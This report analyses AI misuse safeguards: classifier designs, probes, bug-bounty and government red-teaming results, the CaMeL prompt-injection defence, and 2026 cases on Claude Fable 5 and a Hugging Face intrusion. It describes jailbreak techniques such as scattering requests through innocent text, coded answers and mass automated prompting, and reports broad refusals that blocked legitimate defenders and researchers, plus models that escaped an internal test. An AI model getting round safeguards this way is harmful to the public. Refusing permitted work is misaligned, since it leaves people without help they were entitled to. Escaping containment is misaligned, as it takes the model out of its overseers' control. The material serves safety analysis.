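The filters are classifiers, here language models that a developer has trained to tell harmful text from harmless text. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with two. The input classifier reads the user's whole prompt. The output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it, and after every token it estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off. The system can't wait for the complete answer because users see the words as they appear.

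The developer chooses the threshold. A low one stops more attacks and also more innocent conversations.

To train the classifiers, Anthropic starts with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what to block and what to allow. The list for chemical weapons permits explanations of school chemistry and forbids help with buying or purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes example questions and answers for every category. Programs then translate the examples, paraphrase them and wrap them in known jailbreaks, so that the classifiers learn to recognize disguised versions. When a new threat appears, the developer can edit the list and retrain the classifiers without changing the model they guard.

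Deployed safeguards mainly aim to stop universal jailbreaks. Somebody without scientific training who wants to make a weapon needs detailed, correct answers to a long series of questions, and cannot tell when an answer is wrong. Sharma and colleagues used a simple model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets only partial information. If a process had ten independent steps, and only detailed answers were useful, the attacker would have a 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, chance of completing all ten. A universal jailbreak makes success much more likely, because a method that works on the first question will probably work on the other nine.

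### What the first generation cost

Anthropic built a prototype that put robustness ahead of everything else, and invited outsiders to attack it for rewards of up to $15,000. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours in total trying to find a single method to make the model answer ten forbidden questions. They submitted 113 reports, but none described a method that got all ten answered with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. However, the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it useless as a product.

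For the next version, Sharma and colleagues used smaller classifiers, wrote a longer list of permitted content and reset the thresholds, then tested the system on prompts about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 86% of about 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts succeeded against the model alone, compared with 4.4% against the model with classifiers. Running the system took 23.7% more computation. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, a difference of about 19 conversations, which is too few to rule out chance.

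The 0.38 points apply to a system that guards against one kind of weapon. When Sharma and colleagues used the same improved method with the prototype's list, which also covers biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the system wrongly refused about 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic. Refusals also rose more for chemistry questions than for others, so the average understates the effect on chemists and chemistry students.

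A different weakness of the 4.4% figure is that the attack prompts came from a fixed collection and nobody adapted them to the finished system. A public demonstration in February 2025 tested adaptive attacks. Over seven days, 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got all eight answers in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

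Anthropic points out that the demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, but a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In ordinary use, it could investigate accounts that kept triggering them and fix any weaknesses it found.

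### Requests in pieces and answers in code

The first system checked the prompt and the answer separately, and attackers learned to exploit this. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways. An attacker can scatter a harmful request through a long, innocent-looking text, such as a computer program, and have the model put the pieces together. Or the attacker can tell the model to answer in code, so that the answer seems to be about food flavourings when it is really about dangerous chemicals. A classifier that sees only the answer cannot decode it.

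Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced both classifiers with a single "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt. They again paid outsiders to attack the system, and counted a method as a serious weakness if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the usual detail. Attackers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the old design and 2 in 226,000 on the new one, less than half as many per attempt. But the new design used a larger classifier to check the answers, which raised the cost of the filters by 50%.

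### A cheap check before an expensive one

Nearly all conversations are harmless, so sending every one to a large classifier wastes computation. Cunningham and colleagues next tried a cascade, in which a small classifier reads every conversation and passes only suspicious ones to a large classifier. The small classifier used about a third as much computation as the large one and passed on about a tenth of conversations. If the large classifier uses 1 unit of computation per conversation, the cascade uses an average of 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units.

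A cascade also makes false alarms less disruptive. When the small classifier wrongly flags a student's question, the student notices nothing, because the large classifier checks the question and lets it through. The developer can therefore set the first stage to flag questions very readily without annoying many users.

The whole system used less than a fifth as much computation as the exchange classifier. Newer models and better engineering cut the large classifier's own computation by about two-thirds, so much of the reduction did not come from the cascade.

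The biggest saving came from replacing the small classifier with a probe. For every token, a language model computes a long list of internal numbers, called activations, which it normally uses once and discards. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and turns the sum into a probability:

$$p_t = \sigma(w \cdot a_t + b)$$

Here *a*ₜ is the list of activations at token *t*, and *w* and *b* are numbers that the developer sets by training. The function σ converts the sum into a value between 0 and 1, which is the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful. The probe adds little computation because the model has already computed the activations. For Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need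 about 8 billion, or roughly 20,000 times as many.

Training such a probe is awkward because each label describes a whole exchange. Suppose two answers open with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. If training pushed the score at every token towards the label of its exchange, the probe would learn to give the harmless paragraph a middling score. Cunningham and colleagues gave more weight to the tokens with the highest scores, so the opening hardly counted. They also averaged the score over 16 tokens to keep one odd word from triggering an alarm. Without these two changes, more attacks got through.

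In the final system, the probe watches every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The decision then rests on a weighted sum of the two scores:

$$z = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

For instance, if the probe gave a score of 2 and the classifier a score of −3, the weighted sum would be −0.25, which is below a threshold of zero, so the exchange would go through. Combining the scores works better than either alone because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. However, the probe, when tested alone, flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the classifiers did.

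### What the 3.5% is relative to

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems, including their own reconstruction of the 2025 design.

| System | Computation, with the 2025 design as 100% | Serious weaknesses per million attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-classifier cascade | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
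| Probe and classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The 3.5% is a share of the older filters' computation, not the model's. If the older filters added 23.7% to the model's computation, the rebuilt system would add about 0.8%. The conversion is rough because the rebuilt system used different classifiers and guarded a different model, but it agrees with Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, which puts the added computation at roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4's traffic.

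Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, gives a higher figure in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he writes that classifiers account for close to 5% of the total cost of running some models. He does not name the models. A classifier of a given size adds proportionally more to the cost of a small model than a large one, which could explain part of the difference. Amodei worries that competitors could save this money by removing their classifiers. The company that runs a classifier pays for it, while most of the benefit goes to people who are not its customers.

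In a like-for-like comparison, refusals fell by about a third. Cunningham and colleagues measured the rebuilt 2025 design on real traffic and found that it refused 0.073%, compared with 0.05% for the final system. Anthropic reports a drop of 87% because it compares the new rate with an old figure of 0.38%, which was the difference between two refusal rates in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Adding the probe made the filters about eight times cheaper to run, but it increased refusals by nearly two-fifths from the two-classifier cascade's 0.036%.

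The system blocks 0.05% of exchanges, or one in 2,000. Anthropic measured this rate over a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, in a trial run alongside the live service. Some of the blocked exchanges were presumably real attempts at misuse, which would make the false refusal rate lower than 0.05%.

### One weakness in 198,000 attempts

Outsiders spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system and found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, but no universal jailbreak. Anthropic calls the system substantially more robust than its predecessors, but finding only one weakness is limited evidence that it is stronger than the cascade. If the two were equally strong, and each attempt had the same small chance of success, attackers would find one weakness or none in 198,000 attempts about half the time. Even a system as weak as the 2025 design would do that well about 12% of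 the time.

The test conditions also changed. For the two later systems, Cunningham and colleagues replaced half of the forbidden questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave the attackers more help. These changes should have made the attackers more effective, so they probably count in favour of the newer designs. However, expert attackers working outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, though this took considerable effort and automated tools.

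All of these figures come from the company that sells the model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* appeared at ICLR 2026, a peer-reviewed conference, but reviewers do not repeat thousands of hours of attacks. The two teams report some of their own failures. During the tests of the 2025 prototype, for example, a programming error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had correctly flagged a harmful answer.

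Getting past a filter can also make the model less useful to the attacker, because disguising a request takes up some of the model's ability. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two such disguises on Claude Opus 4, its accuracy on doctoral-level science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found that the newer Claude Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning effort, lost only 7.7% of its benchmark performance on average when jailbroken. They also found that the strongest known attack got at least 92% of harmful biology prompts past Anthropic's deployed classifiers.

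### Restricting what an agent may do

A classifier can stop only the attacks it recognizes. Developers can instead defend against prompt injection by limiting what hidden instructions could achieve if the model read them. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called CaMeL that does this.

CaMeL divides the work between two language models. The first sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The second reads the emails, web pages and other material that might contain an attack, and can only return pieces of information, such as a date or an address, to the program. The software that runs the program tracks where each piece came from and checks it against a set of rules before using it.

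When a user asks only for a summary of the morning's emails, the program has no step for forwarding them, and an instruction hidden in an email cannot add one. If the user asked the assistant to send someone a document, a rule could still stop it from using an address that came from an untrusted message.

The restrictions prevent some legitimate work. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks involving email, banking and travel, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for the same kind of system without a defence, so the defence reduced the number of completed tasks by about a twelfth. CaMeL performs worst when the next step depends on what a document says, as when a user asks the assistant to do whatever a colleague's email requests. In return, the protection does not depend on detecting the attack, so rewording the hidden instruction does not help the attacker. The protection covers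 only the assistant's actions, so a malicious email could still cause the assistant to give its user a false summary.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

Outside testers can check the developers' own figures. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, attacks models for several leading companies before and after release, and records how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. The times below come from its *Frontier AI Trends Report* and a talk by Xander Davies, who leads its team of attackers.

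| Comparison | Less protected | Better protected |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| One model, other harms and biological misuse | About 10 minutes | About 5 hours |
| Recent models from two providers | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* explains the first row. The experts broke the earlier model with a jailbreak that was already public, but had to invent a new one for the later model. By then, several companies had added layers of protection, including new safety training, classifiers such as Anthropic's, and faster fixes for jailbreaks that testers reported. The Institute expects a novice would need far longer than its own staff.

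Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, calls hours of effort a "pretty rough metric". The figures come from one team of specialists, whose skill and tools improve from one test to the next. If the team was better equipped when it attacked the later model, the fortyfold increase understates how much the safeguards improved. Luck also affects the figures, since a team may happen to try the right idea first.

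At the time of the talk, protection still varied between models. Simple, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent models, and open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Protection also varied within a single model, where the Institute found harmful requests that the model answered without any jailbreak.

In 2026 the Institute found a universal jailbreak for the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It worked on every malicious request that OpenAI had supplied and took six hours to develop, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the Institute could not verify how well the final version worked. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the team's attack on another model, which the newspaper does not name. When the model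 refused a request, a program sent it thousands of prompts until it complied.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits new training techniques that make the model itself more robust, in addition to the classifiers around it. These figures do not measure how many hours an expert would need to beat the new model.

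### Diminishing returns or well-aimed spending

More capable models were, on average, only slightly harder to fool in a public competition in which people attacked many different models. The Institute compared each model's resistance with its score on GPQA, the science test, and found that differences in the score accounted for just under 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The improvement was much smaller than the fortyfold difference in the first comparison.

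Davies and the Institute's report both conclude that safeguards improve mainly because companies invest in them. The best evidence is the comparison within one model, in which the experts took about 30 times as long to get past the safeguards on biological weapons as those on other harms. The model was equally capable in both areas, but the developer had concentrated its effort on biology. Part of the difference may instead arise because, as the Institute notes, harmful topics with few legitimate uses are easier to block without refusing honest users. Extending the same protection to hacking, where attackers and defenders ask many of the same questions, could cause more false refusals.

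The Institute plotted resistance against a science score, not spending, so the low R² does not show that spending explains the other 90% of the variation.

Large returns to targeted spending are also compatible with diminishing returns, since the first serious effort to protect a neglected topic may achieve a great deal and the tenth very little. Comparing two models is not enough to show whether returns are diminishing. Attack time rose fortyfold between the earlier model and the later one. If the later model's developer spent ten times as much on safeguards as the earlier model's developer, attack time grew faster than spending. If it spent a hundred times as much, attack time grew more slowly than spending, and the average return fell. Nobody outside the companies can say which is closer to the truth, because the Institute does not name the two models and there is no published budget for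 either.

How much a safeguard appears to help also depends on the unit of measurement. Sharma and colleagues took a sample of prompts from people who had attacked their prototype and tried them on models with different layers of defence. With ordinary safety training alone, 14% of the prompts succeeded. Adding an input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%. The output classifier cut the success rate by only 1.5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the input classifier, but it stopped three-quarters of the remaining attacks, nearly as large a share as the six-sevenths that the input classifier had stopped.

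The choice between safeguards and resilience depends on how much harm each prevents, which neither unit measures. A safeguard that takes an expert seven hours to break, or one working day, may stop a curious teenager but barely delay an organized group. Once somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, others can copy it in minutes until the developer fixes the weakness, so the speed of the fix may matter as much as how long the safeguard took to break.

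The costs of safeguards are as hard to estimate as their benefits. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* reports that automated searches for universal jailbreaks used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, an older Nvidia chip, or about 80 of these chips running for a year. That figure leaves out salaries, payments to outside testers and the computation that classifiers use every day. Anthropic's figures give the cost of running its filters but not of developing them. Without spending figures for the same safeguards that testers have evaluated, no one can calculate the return per dollar or tell whether it would fall as spending rises.

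## The Claude Fable 5 suspension and the Hugging Face intrusion of 2026

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its newest model, Claude Fable 5, three days after its release, because researchers at Amazon had found a way past its safeguards. In July, security staff at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, tried to use commercial models to investigate a break-in, but the models refused much of the work. The first case suggests what would happen if governments demanded safeguards that nobody can get past. The second is an example of strict safeguards hindering people who defend computer systems. Most of the evidence about both cases comes from companies with an interest in the outcome.

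### A launch with deliberately broad safeguards

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June alongside Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use, while Mythos 5 went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company moved staff from other teams in the month before the launch to double the number of people working on the safeguards.

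Fable 5's classifiers blocked requests for help with cyberattacks, ambiguous requests such as requests to find security vulnerabilities, and a "safety margin" of requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic made this margin much larger than at any earlier launch. A wide margin makes small jailbreaks less dangerous, because an attacker who gets only slightly past the classifier gets answers that would do little harm.

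Anthropic was even stricter about biology. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company blocked almost all biology questions at launch because building a more precise classifier first would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. A less capable Claude model answered the blocked questions, so biologists and doctors usually got weaker answers while everyone else got the new model sooner.

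*Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that when the testing company Vals AI counted refusals as failures, Fable 5's overall score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but its scores in the restricted fields fell far more. Anthropic conceded in its launch announcement that the safeguards were "stricter than would be ideal".

### The directive of 12 June

On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, gave government officials a report on a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. When they failed, the Commerce Department ordered the company not to give any foreign national, including its own employees, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without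 a licence.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export controls unprecedented. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that night. The legal scholar Peter Swire told Scientific American that the government's real goal had been to block all use, including by Americans.

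The government published little about its reasons for the restrictions. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave no basis for them in his letter, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

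The fullest account of the government's case comes from unnamed people who spoke to Axios. One of them accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said the order would never have come if the company had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated. An official added that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because none surpassed the level Mythos had set.

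Anthropic replied the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. It wrote that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, outside firms and its own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Many users had complained that the safeguards were too broad. Anthropic had also required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could detect and study jailbreaks. It suspected that no company could currently make a model perfectly resistant, and thought it likely that somebody would eventually find a universal jailbreak.

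Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic later found that less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the demonstration. Anthropic's comparison covered only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, so it doesn't show whether the same technique would have worked on flaws that only Fable 5 could find.

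### The objection from security professionals

By 16 June, nearly 150 security leaders had signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the order, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organized the letter. The signatories argued that the order hurt defenders more than attackers and that other leading models had the same weakness, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026).

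Katie Moussouris, whose company Luta Security helps organizations handle vulnerability reports, made the most detailed argument, in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. Anthropic had shown her Amazon's report, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. In her view, the researchers had asked for help that defenders need every day to find flaws, repair them and test the repairs. She concluded that Anthropic could not block this behaviour without making the model worse at defence. She also pointed out that the United States cannot control foreign and open-weight models, many of which she expected to match Fable 5 within months.

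Her fellow signatories had not read the report, so their support adds little to her account of what was in it. The letter's argument is also weaker for Fable 5 than for Mythos 5. A passage quoted in Defense One (2026) describes Fable 5's protections as so aggressive that security professionals joked about them on launch day. If the model refused that much security work, defenders lost less when it was suspended. They could also still use all of Anthropic's remaining models, including Opus 4.8. But the same order removed Mythos 5, which was meant specifically for defensive work.

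### How close to perfect the safeguards had to be

Anthropic warned that recalling models over narrow bypasses would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government applied the same standard to every company. The official who spoke to Axios described a narrower rule, under which only models at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration. Anthropic's warning still seems right for those models. The AI Security Institute has broken every system it has tested, so a rule against any bypass would keep all such models off the market.

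The government did not insist on such a rule. It let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after the order. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. On the day the government lifted the controls, Anthropic said it still expected others to find more jailbreaks, some of them harmful.

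Officials have not explained what level of resistance they would accept. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick referred only to an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, meaning the risk that they would reach people who should not have them. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reports that Anthropic had agreed to proactively look for and address security risks.

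With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, Anthropic has begun drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which could replace the question of whether any bypass exists. Anthropic proposes scoring each jailbreak on four criteria:

- how far it takes the attacker beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily other people could find or obtain it

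A jailbreak that unlocked only capabilities that weaker models already offer would score low on the first criterion. Anthropic describes Amazon's finding this way, so the company's own case would look minor on the scale it proposed. The scale would still give developers and governments a more useful standard to debate than perfect robustness, which no company can achieve.

### More false refusals, then fewer

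Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not publish a rate. Moussouris had predicted roughly this two weeks earlier. If Anthropic was right that any of the tested models could do the same work, the classifier made Fable 5 less useful to honest programmers with almost no reduction in harm. The tradeoff would look more reasonable if the technique could have been extended to more dangerous tasks, which may have been what worried the government.

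Anthropic relaxed the safeguards over the following two months. In August it rewrote the rules for its biology classifier to exempt more harmless uses, then retrained the classifier. Anthropic reports that in its own tests this cut biology questions passed to a weaker model by about 85%. Fable 5 still did not handle questions about virology, toxicology or molecular design, so professional researchers gained much less than patients and students.

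In September Anthropic released a successor, Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that users of its programming tool can expect the cyber safeguards to intervene about 60% less often per session. The drop comes partly from better classifiers and partly from a policy change that lets Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities, but not write code to exploit them. The government had suspended Fable 5 in June after Amazon's researchers got it to identify vulnerabilities.

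Much of the burden on honest users was therefore temporary, and a later launch would have avoided some of it. However, the published figures are all relative, and without the actual rates, nobody outside Anthropic can tell how many harmless requests the safeguards blocked at any stage, or whether relaxing them made the model easier to misuse.

### Refusals in the Hugging Face investigation

The intrusion at Hugging Face lasted from 9 to 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company wanted to use AI to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. Staff first tried leading models through commercial services. The log contained real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then did the analysis on its own computers with GLM-5.2, an open-weight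 model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

In a later report, Hugging Face named the commercial models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and wrote that they had "refused a large part of that work" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). Talos, Cisco's security research group, adds that changing models delayed the response. Hugging Face reported no delay in its disclosure and wrote that AI had let it do in hours what would usually take days. The blocked requests must have taken some time, but Hugging Face did not say how much.

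The refusals did limited damage because Hugging Face had a good substitute, GLM-5.2, and the computers and expertise to run it. The model had come out only a month earlier. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) cites a report that it matched Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. A hospital or water company facing the same refusals without those resources might have had to read the log by hand.

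Critics of safeguards quickly cited the case. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, wrote that the guardrails had "impaired defensive security". Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told Forlini that defenders need models that do not refuse to examine malicious code during an attack. His company's business depends on open models, and he had previously opposed restricting them. However, Hugging Face wrote in its disclosure that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

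Hugging Face also pointed out that its attacker was not bound by any usage policy, though it did not know at the time which models were behind the attack. They were OpenAI models that had escaped from an internal test, and Cisco Talos writes that OpenAI had deliberately removed their guardrails for the test. The attack is therefore not an example of criminals defeating a public model's safeguards or using an open-weight model to avoid them.

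There is also no good reason to blame the refusals on the classifier that Anthropic had added two weeks earlier to satisfy the government. Both Opus and Fable 5 refused, and the investigators were submitting real attack code, which the launch version of Fable 5 would probably have blocked too.

### Why the costs are easier to see than the benefits

Both cases became public because a safeguard failed or obstructed someone with a legitimate purpose. People who give up on an attack because a model refuses to help do not publish reports about it. Collecting more such cases would therefore reveal more of the drawbacks of safeguards but no more of their benefits.

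Two cases are also too few to establish a rate. Hugging Face did not publish how many requests it made or what share the models refused, and other security teams may have had different experiences. No published figure shows how many vulnerabilities went unrepaired while Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were unavailable. A government order made the models unavailable, so any resulting loss should be attributed to the demand for more robustness rather than to the safeguards themselves. Neither case provides an estimate of the harm the safeguards prevented.

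### Vetted access for defenders

Developers can spare many defenders these refusals by checking who they are. The public gets a model with strict safeguards, and people with an approved purpose get the same model with fewer. Mythos 5 worked this way. Gadget Review's *Cybersecurity Experts Revolt Against AI Ban That ‘Helps Attackers More Than Defenders’* reported that 150 organizations in 15 countries had access before the suspension. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, was at first available only to a set of US organizations. Anthropic also runs a Cyber Verification Program, which gives vetted users weaker models with reduced cyber safeguards, and has enrolled the first participants in a similar program for the life sciences.

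OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, is larger. It began in May 2026 and removes many of the filters that block security questions in OpenAI's public models, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program*. One tier, Daybreak Blue, provides the company's main models for common defensive work, and the other, Daybreak Red, gives approved organizations specialized models for more sensitive tasks. OpenAI's *Daybreak for frontline defenders* reports thousands of defenders across 2,000 approved organizations.

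TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* reports that applicants must be willing to share extended personal information. Some smaller organizations can instead get help through an approved security company, which keeps control of the model. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* lists possible safeguards for this arrangement, including identity checks, limits on what the company may test, and logging.

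These figures count only the organizations that were approved. To judge how well vetting spares defenders from the model's restrictions, one would also need to know how many organizations applied, how long they waited, and whether small or foreign ones failed vetting more often. Each approval also gives more people access to a less restricted model, which an impostor or a dishonest employee could misuse.

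Vetted access could have helped Hugging Face only if a provider had approved the company before the attack, for a model that would accept real attack code. It also would not have kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials on Hugging Face's own computers, as using GLM-5.2 did. For both reasons, Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model ready to run on their own machines before an incident.

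Approval also did not protect defenders from the order of 12 June, which cut off the vetted users of Mythos 5 along with the public. A letter described in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) allowed the organizations on the government's list to regain access after two weeks. On 30 June, Anthropic was still discussing with the government when its other partners, in the United States and abroad, could return.

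## How much robustness is enough when a provider has other means

A company can reduce the harm from attacks on its model without making the model more robust. It can check who its users are, have staff review suspicious requests, or close the accounts of people who break its rules. If these measures work well enough, the company can accept a model that attackers sometimes fool. Researchers have made this argument for ordinary businesses that use machine learning and for AI companies whose models might help someone make a biological weapon. The argument is stronger for ordinary businesses because they can usually survive an occasional successful attack.

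### When a robust model pays for itself

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, compared the expected cost of errors from an ordinary model and a robust one. Their ordinary model gets a share *A* of normal inputs right and every attacked input wrong. Their robust model gets a share *A* − *z* of all inputs right, attacked or not. If attacks make up a share *p* of inputs and every error costs the same, the two models break even when

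$$z = A\,p$$

Suppose the ordinary model is right 95% of the time and 1% of inputs are attacks. The robust model is then worth using only if it is at least 94.05% accurate, which is 0.95 points below the ordinary model.

Real robust models do much worse on attacked inputs than this calculation assumes. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues measured a robust network's accuracy at 87.3% on unaltered images and 45.8% on attacked ones, while an ordinary network scored 95.2% on unaltered images. At those accuracies, attacks would have to make up about 15% of inputs before the robust network made fewer errors overall.

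However, an error caused by an attacker often costs more than an honest one. A bank that lends to the wrong customer can go to court, but a fraudster may already have moved the money abroad. If an error under attack costs *k* times as much as any other, the same comparison gives

$$z = \frac{k\,A\,p}{1 - p + k\,p}$$

In the example above, the robust model could give up 8.7 points of accuracy if *k* were 10, and 48 points if *k* were 100. Raff and colleagues advise most companies against building robust models but accept that a large difference in cost could reverse that advice.

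The robust model also costs more to train. If the extra training costs *D* per prediction, the robust model is worth using only when each error costs at least *D*/(*Ap* − *z*). In the example, if *D* is one cent and the robust model loses half a point of accuracy, that threshold is about $2.20 per error. Raff and colleagues write that robust training can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated only a ninefold increase per training step, so an increase as large as Raff's would probably also require a larger network or more data.

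### Which attacks a business should expect

To estimate how likely attacks are, Raff and colleagues sorted them by aim and by how much the attacker knows. An attacker may want to corrupt the training data, extract the data or the model, or make the finished model give a wrong answer. The attacker may know everything about the model, some things, or almost nothing.

They judged that the only realistic threats calling for a robust model are attempts to cause wrong answers by attackers with partial or little knowledge of it. Companies can instead limit data extraction by adding carefully measured randomness to a model's outputs. Attackers with full knowledge usually have easier options. For example, somebody who could secretly alter a hospital scan to fool a diagnostic model could more easily change the patient's record. In one realistic test, attackers with partial knowledge succeeded at most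 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attackers with full knowledge.

The researchers then examined eight published cases, most of them from a catalogue kept by the research organization MITRE. They asked whether a real attacker would gain anything, whether an easier method existed, and whether a measure outside machine learning would have stopped the attack.

A Chinese government tax office used facial recognition to confirm the identity of people submitting invoices. Criminals animated stolen photographs with deepfake software so that the faces seemed to respond, and obtained $77 million. Raff and colleagues recommend fingerprints or, better, in-person registration followed by a cryptographic key for signing invoices. A more robust face-recognition model would still have left the office dependent on a weak form of identification.

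They also recommend having people check a random sample of the model's predictions. This reduces errors and helps a company estimate *p*. If reviewers examine 300 randomly chosen inputs and find no attacks, the company can be about 95% confident that attacks make up less than 1% of inputs, provided the reviewers can recognize an attack.

Robust models are still necessary in some cases. The antivirus company Cylance sold a detector that ran on customers' own computers, where anyone could inspect how it worked. By copying text from its list of trusted programs into malicious files, an attacker could make the detector classify them as harmless. Raff and colleagues see robust training as one of the few workable remedies. They also advise governments, banks and companies whose models other businesses build on to invest in robustness. Other companies should plan for it in the long run, because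 attackers will target the model once ordinary security has blocked easier attacks.

The ratings rest on the researchers' judgement, and a list of published incidents leaves out attacks that nobody noticed. The advice also doesn't exempt the large AI developers. Thousands of businesses build on their models, and governments use them, so these developers are among the suppliers that Raff and colleagues say should pursue robustness.

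### A plan that expects jailbreaks

Users of the forum LessWrong discussed the same question about these developers when Claude 2 and GPT-4 were the leading models. Aidan O'Gara argued that robustness deserved more research because models might soon help terrorists make biological weapons and did not reliably refuse harmful requests. O'Gara cited tests in which automatically generated prompts got past GPT-4's safeguards in 46.9% of attempts and Claude 2's in 2.1%.

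Greenblatt (2024), in *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs*, replied that a provider could prevent catastrophic misuse with models no more robust than those. He assumed that amateurs trying to build a biological weapon would need hours of advice, and therefore hundreds of queries. This would give the provider many chances to catch them, and it would need to succeed only once.

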